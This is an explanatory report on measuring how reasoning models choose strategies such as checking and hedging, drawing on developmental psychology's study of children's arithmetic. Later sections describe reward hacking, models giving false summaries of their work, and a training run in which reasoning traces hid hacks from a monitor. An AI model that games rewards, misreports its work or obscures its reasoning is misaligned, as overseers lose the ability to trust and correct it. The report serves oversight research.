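# Measuring how reasoning models choose their strategies, with methods from developmental psychology

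## What is the difference between having a strategy and choosing it well?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Developers usually make one by reinforcement learning, in which they have a model attempt many problems and adjust it to make whatever led to success more likely. The trace often includes a second calculation to check the first, and sometimes an admission that the answer may be wrong. Psychologists who study how children learn arithmetic have dealt with a similar mix of strategies since the 1980s, because the same child will recall one sum from memory and count out the next. A test score combines the effects of which strategies a child has and which one the child picks for a given problem, but these psychologists have developed ways to measure the two separately.

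The distinction matters for models too, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two reasoning models take a test of 50 easy and 50 hard problems. Each checks its work on 50 problems and gets 75 right. The first model checks the hard problems. It gets 45 easy problems and 30 hard ones right, including ten hard ones that it corrected after checking. The second model checks the easy problems. It gets all 50 of them right, as it would have without checking, and 25 of the hard ones.

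Suppose checking would also correct ten of the second model's answers to hard problems. The model could then score 85 by moving its checks to the other half of the test, without learning anything new or checking more often. The first model can't improve this way. A developer would have to make it better at solving problems or at checking. But both models have an accuracy of 75 percent and a checking rate of 50 percent, so neither average distinguishes them.

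### What training does to a trace

A reasoning model starts out as a base model, a network that has learned to continue text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers then give it problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. They typically tell the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of markers and its answer inside another, as in the instruction printed in full in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the method's three main ideas as generating several attempts, evaluating them with an outside signal, and raising the probability of the successful reasoning. The signal can be as crude as the one the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its models, which gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, according to Science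 News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

A model can learn to check its work without written examples to copy. DeepSeek says its model R1 learned to do so from rewards for correct answers, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports. But the reward depends only on the answer, and training reinforces whole reasoning paths that end well, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes. If a model solves a problem in two lines and then checks it three times needlessly, the attempt still gets the full reward of 1, and training reinforces the useless checks too. On hard problems, attempts with a good check succeed more often than attempts without one, so training favors checking. On easy problems, both kinds of attempt succeed, so the reward doesn't discourage needless checks unless the developer also penalizes length. A plain 1-or-0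 reward gives a model even less reason to admit doubt, because "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong guess.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities as an open debate. Base models already backtrack and verify before any such training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviors it already had. If that is right, this training mostly changes how a model chooses its strategies, and we would want to measure that choice.

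### Strategies in a sum and in a trace

A strategy is one of several procedures that could be used to solve the same problem. To add 8 + 5, a child may recall 13, count up from 8, or make ten first (8 + 2, then 3 more). All three give the same answer if done correctly, but they take different amounts of time and lead to different kinds of errors.

A model has similar options at the end of a calculation. It can answer at once, answer and then check, or solve the problem a second way and compare the results. Verification means checking a step or an answer before relying on it, for instance by substituting a solution back into the original equation. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification from evaluation, a broader judgment of whether the whole approach is making progress. Hedging means telling the reader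 that an answer is uncertain, or declining to give one.

Strategies are harder to separate in a model's reasoning trace than in a child's arithmetic. *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (2024) found that models, like people, may switch strategies partway through a single logic problem, so a trace may need more than one label. Also, a sentence that reads like a check may have had no effect on the answer.

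The scheme for describing all this comes from a classroom study, *Four Aspects of Strategic Change* (Lemaire and Siegler, 1995). The study followed French second graders through the year in which they learned single-digit multiplication, and recorded their speed, accuracy and strategy use three times. Children normally become faster and more accurate as they learn, and *Four Aspects of Strategic Change* showed that at least four changes can produce this improvement: children may take up new strategies, use the most efficient of their old ones more often, carry out each strategy better, or choose among strategies more adaptively. Each change corresponds to something one can measure at a single moment, for a child or for a model. The examples below are again invented.

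| Quantity | What it describes | Example from addition | Example from verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repertoire | The set of strategies a solver is able to carry out | A child can recall a sum, count up, or go by way of ten | A model can redo a calculation or put the answer back into the equation |
| Distribution | How often the solver uses each strategy | The child recalls 60 sums in 100 and counts out the other 40 | The model checks 50 answers in 100 |
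| Efficiency | The accuracy and cost of a strategy when the solver carries it out | Counting up takes the child six seconds and gives the right sum nine times in ten | Redoing a calculation costs 300 tokens and repairs one wrong answer in three |
| Selection | Which strategy the solver uses on which problem | The child recalls 2 + 2 and counts out 8 + 5 | The model checks long multiplications and leaves 2 + 2 alone |

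Strategy selection describes which strategy a solver used on which problem. Adaptivity is how closely those choices match what works best for that solver on that problem. The best strategy depends partly on the solver, so a child who has trouble remembering sums may be right to count instead.

The two models from the start have the same distribution but differ in selection. They also show how easily selection can be mistaken for efficiency. Checking raised the first model's score on the hard problems from 20 to 30. But the model got 60 percent of its checked answers right and 90 percent of its unchecked ones, so a naive comparison would conclude that checking does harm. Checking changed nothing for the second model, but that model got 100 percent right with a check and 50 percent without, so checking seems to double its accuracy. Both comparisons are misleading because the models chose which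 problems to check. Psychologists avoid this problem with the choice/no-choice method, which adds conditions where the solver must use one given strategy on every problem.

### Waves instead of stages

For much of the twentieth century, developmental psychologists believed that a child thinks in one way at a given age and later moves up to a better way, a view that owes a good deal to Jean Piaget. Robert Siegler, who wrote the multiplication study with Patrick Lemaire, argued against it, most fully in his 1996 book *Emerging Minds*. In Siegler's account, known as overlapping waves, a child has several strategies at the same time. If one plots how often the child uses each strategy against age, the curves rise and fall and overlap one another.

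A summary of one of Siegler's research grants, on the grant database Grantome, lists the theory's claims. People typically have several ways of thinking about something. As they develop, they change how often they use each one and add new ones. Children choose among them adaptively from early on, and get better at choosing with experience. A child's existing understanding of a subject limits which new strategies the child will come up with.

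On this view, the staircase is largely a product of averaging. Researchers who describe each age group by its most common strategy will see a step wherever that strategy changes, even if every child was using three strategies before the step and three after it. Siegler titled a 1987 study of children's addition *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies*.

Later evidence fits the waves fairly well. Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018), in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, asked 155 Italian third and fifth graders after each problem how they had solved it. The younger children counted more, and the older ones more often recalled the answer or broke the numbers into easier parts, but every strategy appeared in both grades. Much younger children show the same variety. Bruce Bower, in *Learning in Waves*, describes an experiment in which toddlers aged one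 and a half and two and a half had to get a toy from the middle of a table, using six tools of which only one worked properly. Nearly all of them tried three or four strategies over the session, such as asking their mother for help.

Bower also reports several findings that a staircase model of development would not predict. Children who discover a better strategy often go back to a worse one for a while. They discover strategies when they are succeeding as well as when they are failing. Those who start with several strategies, even wrong ones, frequently learn more than those who start with one or two correct ones. Most of these findings come from microgenetic studies, which observe the same children repeatedly while their strategies are changing. Bower cautions that some childhood abilities may involve too few strategies for this method to reveal much.

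The claim that children choose strategies adaptively from an early age also has support from outside arithmetic. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which compares how flexibly models and people reason, cites work in which children aged three to seven heard a mix of plain and trick questions. One trick question asks how a driver could see a cow on an unlit road with no moon and the headlights off, and the answer is that it is daytime. The children gradually learned which questions needed an inventive answer and which they could take literally.

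None of this is a reason to expect a language model to develop as a child does, because the theory is about people. The four quantities are only a way to record strategy use, and they would work just as well if models turned out to change in abrupt steps.

### Why checks and doubts matter to supervisors

Verification and hedging are oversight-relevant behaviors, which this report defines as behaviors that affect how well people can judge when to trust or correct a model. A person reviewing a model's work can rarely redo all of it, so they have to decide which parts to check.

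How well a model's reasoning reads is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Li and colleagues compared traces from 15 models with recordings of people thinking aloud on the same 30 problems, and used another language model to score both for features such as logical coherence. People's coherence scores were 77 percent higher in their correct attempts than in their incorrect ones. The gap for models was less than a quarter as large. The exact ratio deserves little weight because speech differs from written traces. But a reviewer who waits for a model's argument to sound confused will miss many of its errors, so an explicit check or an explicit doubt is more valuable, provided that it comes in the right place.

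How useful warnings are depends on which answers they are attached to. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 25 of them wrong, and attaches warnings to 30. If 20 of the warnings are on wrong answers, two-thirds of the answers with a warning are wrong, compared with about 7 percent of those without one. If all 30 are on correct answers, they mislead the reader, because 36 percent of the answers without a warning are wrong. If all 100 answers have a warning, the reader learns nothing from it, since an answer with a warning is still wrong 25 percent of the time. A reader who sees the same warning on every answer will reasonably stop reading it, and will then miss it when it matters.

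Too much checking wastes computation and time, and it makes traces longer to read. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classified the rechecks in models' traces, found that roughly 85 to 95 percent only confirmed what the model had already written, and concluded that models often overuse checking. That is plausible, but the figure does not establish it. Checking that repairs one answer in ten may be worthwhile if the errors would have been serious, and a check that finds nothing can still have been a sensible choice beforehand. The figure is also an average, so it does not show whether the fruitless checks were on trivial steps or on difficult ones that the model happened to get right.

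### How much of this anyone has tried on models

Researchers have tried most of the parts separately. *Comparing Inferential Strategies* identified strategies response by response, much as psychologists do with children. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) studied how models select strategies. On logic puzzles with few candidate variables, models with and without reasoning training mostly went through the possible pairs, and as the number of variables grew, they shifted to ruling candidates out one trial at a time. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) used prompts to steer models toward particular strategies on logical problems. No single strategy improved accuracy consistently, so a model that chose well among them could do better than one that always used the same strategy.

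Some work has also studied how strategies change over training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial grammar with known rules, which made it possible to classify every step a model wrote. Reinforcement learning first strengthened single-rule steps and only later favored steps that combined several rules. *A Small Math Model* (2025) works in the other direction, using an architecture that borrows from language models to rebuild Siegler's theory of how children choose strategies.

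Li and colleagues come closest to proposing the whole program. They cite Siegler's 1996 book and suggest studying saved versions of a model from successive stages of training, as microgenetic studies follow children, but they leave this as future work. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared one model's results when it must check every problem, when it can't check any, and when it is free to choose, and then repeated the comparison as training went on. Nobody appears to have done this for hedging either.

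## How can one tell which strategy was used on a single problem?

Judging whether a model checks its work on the right problems requires knowing which problems it checked. An average over many problems may point to the wrong strategy. For about 15 years, psychologists accepted a simple account of how first and second graders add small numbers because it predicted their solution times well, but the children turned out to be using the strategy it described on only about one problem in three.

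### An average that hid four strategies

Psychologists call counting up from the larger number the "min" strategy, after the minimum of the two numbers. On 3 + 6, a child who uses it starts from 6 and counts up three steps: 7, 8, 9. If each step takes about the same time, solution times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and the larger number shouldn't affect them.

The evidence came from timing children. In an early study, *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts*, first graders solved addition problems on three days while the experimenters recorded each answer and how long it took. The analysis concentrated on the third day, when the children knew the routine and were told to answer as quickly as possible. The min model later did well in many such tests. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) notes that its prediction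 held for groups and for individual children, in Europe and in North America, and in standard and special education, but goes on to say that the model is wrong despite all this support.

The 1987 study of children's addition, *The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies*, changed Siegler's mind. In addition to the usual solution times, it collected the children's own accounts of how they had solved the problems. The children described five approaches, most of them reported using at least three, and they reported min on only 36 percent of trials. Yet the times, averaged over all trials, again rose in a straight line with the smaller number, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would have concluded that the children consistently used min.

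Siegler then sorted the solution times by the strategy the child reported on each trial. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the min model explained 86 percent of the variance, a better fit than in the data as a whole or in earlier studies. On trials with each of the other strategies, it explained less than 40 percent.

A mixture of strategies can produce the average times expected from a single strategy. Suppose that recalling a sum takes two seconds and that counting from one takes a second per number. If 80 percent of children recall 2 + 2, 60 percent recall 3 + 3, 50 percent recall 5 + 5, and the rest count from one, the average times are 2.4, 3.6 and 6 seconds. They rise by 1.2 seconds for each unit of the smaller number, as the min model predicts, although none of the children used the min strategy. Real children also tend to recall the answer when both numbers are small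 and to count from one when both are large.

Sorting the times by reported strategy also tested the reports. If the children had been making up their explanations, the trials they described as min would have fitted the min model no better than the others. Neither the times nor the reports can identify the strategy alone, but here each provided a check on the other.

Video gives a third kind of evidence. In a later study by Siegler and Eric Jenkins, four- and five-year-olds solved seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. The researchers identified the strategy on each trial from the child's explanation and a recording of what the child did. Some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number, and there the recording is better evidence than the explanation. The recording doesn't help when a child sits still and silent before answering.

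Errors are a fourth possible kind of evidence, but they are of limited use. A child who works out 8 × 4 by adding fours may add seven or nine of them and get 28 or 36. But Siegler points out that children make the same sorts of mistakes when they recall products from memory. In his account, a child who has often reached a wrong answer by adding comes to associate that answer with the problem. So one can't tell from an answer of 36 whether the child added or remembered.

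### Where children's reports fail

Caviola and colleagues review the known weaknesses of self-reports. Reports may be invalid for fast, automatic processes. Children may overreport strategies that stand out and underreport quick ones with few steps. Some children also lack the words to explain what they did. In a second experiment, Caviola and colleagues had another group of third and fifth graders choose their strategy from a list based on answers from the first experiment. The results were broadly the same. A list helps children who struggle to explain their strategy, but it can't help a child who never noticed using a shortcut.

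Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, found a task that reveals such unnoticed shortcuts. They gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add and subtract all the numbers, which is slow, or see that the fives cancel and answer 18. On every trial, the researchers recorded the child's explanation and the solution time. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, explains how they combined the two measures.

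| Label | Solution time | Explanation and visible behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 8 seconds or more | The child added and subtracted all three numbers |
| Negation | No fixed limit | The child added the first two numbers, then answered without explicitly subtracting the third |
| Shortcut | Within 4 seconds | The child reported no adding or subtracting, and none was visible |
| Unconscious shortcut | Within 4 seconds | The child reported computing, but no computing was visible |
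| Computation/shortcut | More than 4 seconds | The child reported the shortcut |

Of the 39 children tested, the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first of eight weekly sessions went on to the main experiment. In four of the later sessions, half of these children got only problems with a shortcut, while the others got an even mix of problems with and without one.

A researcher who relied on the children's reports would have dated most discoveries of the shortcut too late. Almost 90 percent of the children used an "unconscious shortcut" before their first report, meaning that they took the shortcut while still claiming to compute. Solution times averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before a child first did this and less than three seconds on the trial itself. Children who got only shortcut problems used the unconscious shortcut on 80 percent of the three trials just before their first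 reported use, compared with 9 percent of trials in the experiment as a whole.

The solution times are good evidence that the children hadn't done what they said. It is harder to establish whether the children were unaware of the shortcut. A second grader might notice that the fives cancel and still think that an adult who asks about arithmetic wants to hear about adding. Siegler and Stern propose instead that a child starts using a strategy before it is active enough for the child to report it. Their explanation correctly predicted that children who saw only shortcut problems would go from unreported to reported use in fewer trials. Under either explanation, the label "computation" would have been wrong for these trials.

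### Inferring the strategy without asking

Psychologists can also try to work out the strategy from answers and times alone. *Detecting Strategies in Developmental Psychology* describes two established approaches. In rule assessment, researchers choose problems on which each candidate strategy leads to a different pattern of right and wrong answers, then see which pattern a child's answers match. In latent class analysis, researchers use a statistical procedure to find groups of children with similar patterns, then interpret the groups themselves. The paper favors a newer method that combines the two, in which researchers specify candidate strategies beforehand and use Bayesian inference to estimate which one produced each person's answers.

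Such methods can show that a child is using a different strategy from an adult, rather than the same one less well. Jones and colleagues asked 90 children and 30 adults to find the middle of clouds of dots. Children often do poorly at averaging by eye, usually explained as imperfect use of an adult strategy. The researchers fitted nine plausible strategies to each person's responses, trial by trial, to test whether the children were instead carrying out a worse strategy well, which an accuracy score alone could not show.

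The most detailed recent example is *Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits in Children* (Lasnick, Park and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed data from 63 children aged eight to ten, 27 of them with dyscalculia, a persistent difficulty with arithmetic. The children judged whether sums such as 5 + 3 = 7 were correct while in a brain scanner. For every trial, the researchers' statistical model estimates the probability of each strategy: recalling the answer, counting, or breaking the numbers into easier parts.

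The model assumes that a child always tries recall first. The probability of staying with it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(μ + η))

where μ is the child's general tendency to rely on memory and η is how easily children recall that particular sum. When the two add up to 0, the probability is one half, and when they add up to 2, it is about 88 percent. A child who gives up on recall switches to counting or to breaking up the numbers. Each strategy has its own drift rate, a measure of how quickly evidence for the right answer builds up. A high drift rate makes fast, correct answers likely. Counting slows down as the smaller number grows, and breaking up the numbers slows down with each extra step.

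To label a trial, one then combines how likely the child is to use each strategy on that problem with how likely each strategy is to produce the observed answer and response time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child has a 70 percent chance of recalling a sum and a 30 percent chance of counting. The child answers correctly after four seconds, which is six times as likely under counting as under recall. The probability that the child counted is then 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.7), or 72 percent. Unlike a child's report, this estimate includes a measure of its uncertainty.

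Because of that uncertainty, a study that reports only the most probable strategy for each trial can even be wrong about which strategy is most common. In Lasnick and colleagues' model, recall had an average probability of 46.8 percent across all trials and counting 43.6 percent. But when they assigned each trial to its most probable strategy, counting accounted for 53.6 percent of trials and recall for 38.8 percent.

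Children with dyscalculia used the three strategies about as often as the other children but carried out all of them less efficiently. Their strategy choices were also less adaptive, although the evidence for that was weaker.

To validate the strategy labels, Lasnick and colleagues showed that they changed sensibly with the size of the sum. The model estimated that children broke up the numbers on 0.7 percent of small problems, 12.6 percent of medium ones and 33.7 percent of large ones, while recall dropped from 55.5 percent on small problems to 4.4 percent on medium ones and 7.1 percent on large ones. This pattern is reassuring, but it is partly built into the model, which already has terms for how easy each sum is to recall and how long it takes to count. Comparing the labels with the children's own reports on the same trials would be a stricter test. The model can also assign only the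 strategies it contains. A child may reject 5 + 3 = 7 because two odd numbers can't make an odd sum, and the model would still have to label this as recall, counting or breaking up the numbers.

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model of this general kind to people and language models. In its game, one of four buttons turns up red 90 percent of the time and the other three do so half the time. The player presses buttons for two to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the button that favors red. The researchers collected 100 games from each of 46 people and at least 1,400 from each language model at each level of reasoning effort.

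They then described each player with four quantities: how evenly the player remembers the evidence, how consistently the player acts on it, any fixed preference for certain buttons, and how well the player avoids unavailable ones. Memory works as follows. After each round, the accumulated evidence h becomes

h(new) = (1 − β) × h(old) + evidence from this round

With β at 0, all rounds count equally. With β at 0.2, the first of five rounds keeps only 41 percent of its weight by the end, because the player has multiplied that weight by 0.8 four times. With β at −0.2, earlier rounds count more than later ones, and the first counts about twice as much as the last.

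In one game played by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the evidence shifted partway through from favoring button C to favoring button A. The model's estimated memory shifted too at high reasoning effort, but stayed with C at low effort. Across the models tested, more reasoning generally brought β closer to zero and made the final choice depend more on the evidence, but it improved the models' button presses much less. Simulated players with the fitted values reproduced the main features of how people and models had played.

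This approach doesn't need the reasoning trace, so a misleading trace can't distort it. But it describes a player's habits over many games, and can't identify a check in a single attempt at a problem. It also requires a task simple enough that one can calculate what a perfect player would believe after every round. Nobody can do that for ordinary mathematics problems, so most work on models starts from the text.

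### Labeling a reasoning trace

The easiest way to find checks in a trace is to search for phrases such as "wait" or "let me double-check". A program can search millions of traces this way and will give the same result every time. But it will miss a check when a model recalculates a product without announcing it, and it will wrongly count one when a model writes "let me verify" and then only repeats its answer. Such a count can be useful for comparing traces in the same style, but it is risky for following a model through training, which may change the wording without changing the strategy, or the reverse.

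A second language model can act as a judge and read the passage in context. A researcher writes a coding guide, with rules such as "mark a check only if the text recomputes or tests a result it has already stated", and the judge applies it to every trace. Li and colleagues labeled some 170,000 traces this way, far more than people could have read. The judge needn't be as capable as the model whose traces it reads. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used the older GPT-4o to check the traces of OpenAI's o3-mini for reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task properly. They found that reading the traces can work far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

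A judge's errors can be hard to notice, so researchers compare its labels with those of a person or another judge. The percentage of traces on which the two agree can be badly misleading. Suppose two judges each label 90 of 100 traces as containing a check, and they agree on 84 of the 100. If they had assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on 82 traces on average, because both would have labeled 81 as containing a check and 1 as not containing one.

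Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each judge had instead found checks in half of the traces, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 84 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. The correction is especially important for reasoning models because some check so often that two careless judges would agree most of the time.

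Two judges can apply a label consistently, and so have a high kappa, even when the label is wrong. For example, two language models may both label "let me verify" as a check when no check follows. At least some of their labels should be compared with those of people who have worked through the problem and can tell whether the text tests anything.

An overall kappa can also hide judge errors that vary with problem difficulty, which would ruin a study of strategy selection. Suppose a model checks its work on half of the easy problems and half of the hard ones. Its traces on hard problems are longer, and the judge wrongly finds a check in 30 percent of the long traces that have none. The measured rates are then 50 percent for easy problems and 65 percent for hard ones. The model appears to adapt its checking to difficulty, but the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. To guard against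 this, researchers would have to measure those errors separately for easy and hard problems, and for short and long traces.

Researchers can also look for signs of a strategy in the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "checking", from these numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each token's activations with a few active features, and it doesn't need labels in advance. Venhoff and colleagues used one to sort the steps of reasoning traces.

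Activations can, in principle, reveal a check that doesn't appear in the trace. But a probe is trained on labels, and if those come from a judge that counts empty phrases as checks, the probe will learn to detect empty phrases. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the network. To show that the model uses it, one has to change the activations that encode it and see whether the answer changes.

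Guiomar and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tried, combining this with their fitted quantities. Their statistical model predicts what a player should believe after each round of the button game, so one could look for that estimate in the reasoning model's activations. The labels would then come from the reasoning model's choices rather than its text, which would avoid much of the problem with judges.

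### Traces that contain several strategies

In a single trace, a model may solve an equation, then make a mistake when substituting the solution to check it. After finding a mismatch, it may solve the equation again by another method and give its first answer. Coding the trace by the length of each part would classify it as mostly solving. Coding each strategy as present or absent would record both the substitution and the second solution. Neither method would show that the substitution wrongly suggested an error and the second solution confirmed the first answer.

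Siegler and Stern's task suggests how to avoid inventing too many strategies. They counted five, but Siegler and Araya later built a computer simulation with only two, computation and the shortcut, and it reproduced all five patterns of behavior. The other three appeared when the shortcut interrupted computation at different points. For example, if the interruption came after the simulation had added the first two numbers, its behavior looked like negation. Siegler concluded that there were probably only two strategies at the level of mechanisms.

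The same may be true of many mixed traces. A check that the model starts and drops after a line is more plausibly an interrupted check than a separate strategy. Similarly, in Lasnick and colleagues' model of arithmetic, a child may switch to counting after giving up on recall.

For traces, this suggests labeling individual passages before labeling the whole attempt. A researcher could divide the trace wherever the immediate goal changes, label each passage, and record the order. For each check, it would help to note what result it tests, whether the model finished it, whether it found a discrepancy, and whether the answer changed afterward. The researcher could then use a rule fixed in advance to give the attempt one label based on the sequence, such as "answered after at least one completed check". Researchers with other questions could apply different rules to the same passages.

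It is safer for the rule to record whether the model completed a check of each stated result before using it than to count passages. A longer trace has more room for every kind of passage, so a count will make any model look more thorough on the problems where it writes most. A count can also make a model that checks one risky step look less thorough than one that rechecks its final line five times.

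### Can one believe the trace?

Even a careful label for a trace describes only what the model wrote, just as a label for a child's report describes only what the child said. A trace could be more trustworthy, though, because the model writes it before answering, whereas children in these studies explained themselves afterward. Each token the model writes also becomes part of the input for the next, so if it writes out a long multiplication, the written digits may be what produces the result.

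But reasoning traces can be unreliable and can diverge from the model's internal processes, according to Guiomar and colleagues, who cite a series of studies from 2023 to 2025, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Rewarding correct answers also does not ensure that the written steps affect the answer, as the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* indicates.

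An omission from a reasoning trace can mislead as much as a fabrication. *Why do models task game* examines models, chiefly DeepSeek v4 Pro, that misrepresent the work they have done. Often the trace contains no plan to deceive, just a line such as "Let me summarize what I've done", followed by a false summary. The study leaves open how far this reflects an intention to deceive and how far a habit that happens to produce false statements. Either way, a judge looking for dishonest reasoning in such a trace would find nothing to label.

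With children, solution time provided a check that didn't depend on the child's report. If a child answered in two seconds but claimed to have added three numbers, the time showed that the account was false. The length of a model's trace can't provide the same check, because it is a property of the text being checked. If a model pads its trace with an empty recheck of 300 tokens, that adds as much length as a real one would, so the length doesn't reveal the padding.

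In October 2026 Google published a case of a trace becoming less informative during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts (here meaning reward hacking, not clever methods like the children's) accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The data came from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

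Over the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the traces, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks with no mention in the trace rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The model was probably taking more shortcuts, but someone tracking only the wording would have concluded that it was taking far fewer.

The three figures measure different things, and a rough calculation shows how much the choice of measure matters. If there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, and hacks became more common at the same rate as the features associated with them, there would be 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of mentioned hacks, which a reader of the traces could have spotted, would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80, while the word count fell by 61 percent. So the traces that still mentioned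 a hack presumably did so in fewer or less obvious words. The count from a judge that read each trace in context would have fallen less than the count from a keyword search did, but the judge would still have missed more than a third of the hacks by the end.

The penalty is the likely cause. In a comparable run after Google hid the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout. Baker and colleagues had already named this risk, "promoting obfuscation", in their title. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, if a teacher took off marks for counting on fingers, children would learn to say that they just knew the answer.

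The danger probably varies between models. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models control their written reasoning, and that Gemini models generally do better on it than OpenAI's. A model that can shape its trace on request isn't necessarily hiding anything, but the more easily it can do so, the less one can infer from the absence of a phrase.

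For verification and hedging, the pressure could just as well run the other way. A developer who rewarded visible checks would probably get more text that looks like checking, whether or not the model caught more errors. The Google run didn't test this, but it showed that training can move the wording of a trace and the behavior behind it in opposite directions.

### Tests that don't depend on the trace being honest

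Researchers can return a model to the same point in its reasoning repeatedly, which they can't do with a child, so they can run experiments on a single attempt. Suppose a model works out that a train arrives at 4:48, checks its work, and answers 4:48. Researchers can cut the trace just before the check, have the model continue from there 100 times, and do the same from just after the check. If 60 of the earlier continuations and 97 of the later ones end in 4:48, the check made that answer much more likely. If both figures are 97, the check made no difference to this answer.

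The check might still work even with that second result. To find out, one can plant an error by changing 4:48 to 4:38 in the trace, let the model write its check, and count how often it recovers. A model that repairs 80 of 100 planted errors is checking, however it words the check, while one that writes "this is consistent" after nearly all of them is not. A planted error that the model would never have made may be unusually easy for it to spot, so it's best to use errors copied from its own failed attempts.

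Deleting the check and letting the model continue can fail to show that checking matters, because the model may write another check a few lines later and give the same answer. To avoid this, one would have to remove every later check too, or make the model answer immediately. Guiomar and colleagues note more generally that longer traces allow for more candidate computations, which makes it harder to attribute an answer to any one of them.

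Changing the prompt can uncover influences that the trace omits. Suppose a model answers 4:48 on 95 of 100 runs. The researcher adds "a colleague of mine got 4:38" to the problem, and now 40 runs end in 4:38. If the traces in those runs contain a normal-looking calculation and don't mention the colleague, they omit what changed the answer. The same design can be used to study checking. The researcher can add a remark that errors would have serious consequences, then test whether the model repairs more planted errors or only writes more about being careful.

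These experiments need their own controls. Adding a hint to the prompt changes its length and tone as well as its content, so the comparison prompt should have a similar line that gives no hint. With enough attempts, a researcher can nearly always find some change that makes a behavior disappear, so finding one isn't enough. The result is stronger evidence if the researcher predicted it from a particular explanation and if a second, quite different change has the same effect.

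Researchers can also design the task so that the result reveals the strategy. For example, someone who has to enter a partial sum while adding three numbers shows which two they added first. If a model has a calculator, the log of calls shows whether the model used it to recalculate anything, whatever its reasoning contains. This log comes close to the video recordings of children, but it misses calculations that the model does without the tool.

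Rerunning an attempt hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, and it shows what a model tends to do from a given point, which doesn't establish for certain what it did on the original run. Researchers could label all the traces with a judge and run these experiments on a random sample, taken separately from easy and hard problems, to estimate how often the labels are wrong. When a label and an experiment disagree, it would be worth following Siegler and Stern, who kept the trials on which children answered in three seconds but said they had computed the answer, and gave those trials their own label. A study of models could likewise count separately the written checks that repair nothing and the planted errors that the model repairs without writing a check.

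## How can a strategy's value be measured apart from the choice to use it?

Even when every attempt is labeled correctly, comparing the accuracy of a model's checked and unchecked answers is misleading if the model chose which problems to check, as the two models with 75 percent accuracy did.

### How good choices can make checking look bad

In this invented example, a test has 50 easy and 50 hard problems. Checking raises a model's accuracy from 95 to 97 percent on the easy problems and from 40 to 60 percent on the hard ones. When the model is free to choose, it checks 10 easy problems and 40 hard ones. The table shows the expected number of correct answers.

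| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, checked | 9.7 of 10 | 24 of 40 | 33.7 of 50 (67.4%) |
| Free choice, unchecked | 38 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Checking required | 48.5 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 78.5 of 100 (78.5%) |
| Checking forbidden | 47.5 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 67.5 of 100 (67.5%) |

Checking raises accuracy by 11 points, as the last two rows show. In the free runs, accuracy is still 16.6 points lower on checked problems than on unchecked ones, because 80 percent of the checked problems are hard, compared with 20 percent of the unchecked ones.

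Comparing checked and unchecked answers separately for easy and hard problems fixes this here, but only because the example assumes that the model picks at random which hard problems to check. If it instead checks a hard problem when its first calculation went badly, the checked problems start out with worse answers, and checking looks less effective than it is, even among problems of equal difficulty. A researcher can also adjust for topic, length and other factors, but can never be sure of having found everything the model responded to, so it is more reliable to take the choice away from the model.

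Doing so also provides a baseline for the free runs, in which the model chooses for itself. In those runs it gets 75.7 percent right, 2.8 percentage points less than when it checks everything, with half as many checks. Whether 2.8 more correct answers per 100 problems justify another 50 checks depends on the resources each check uses.

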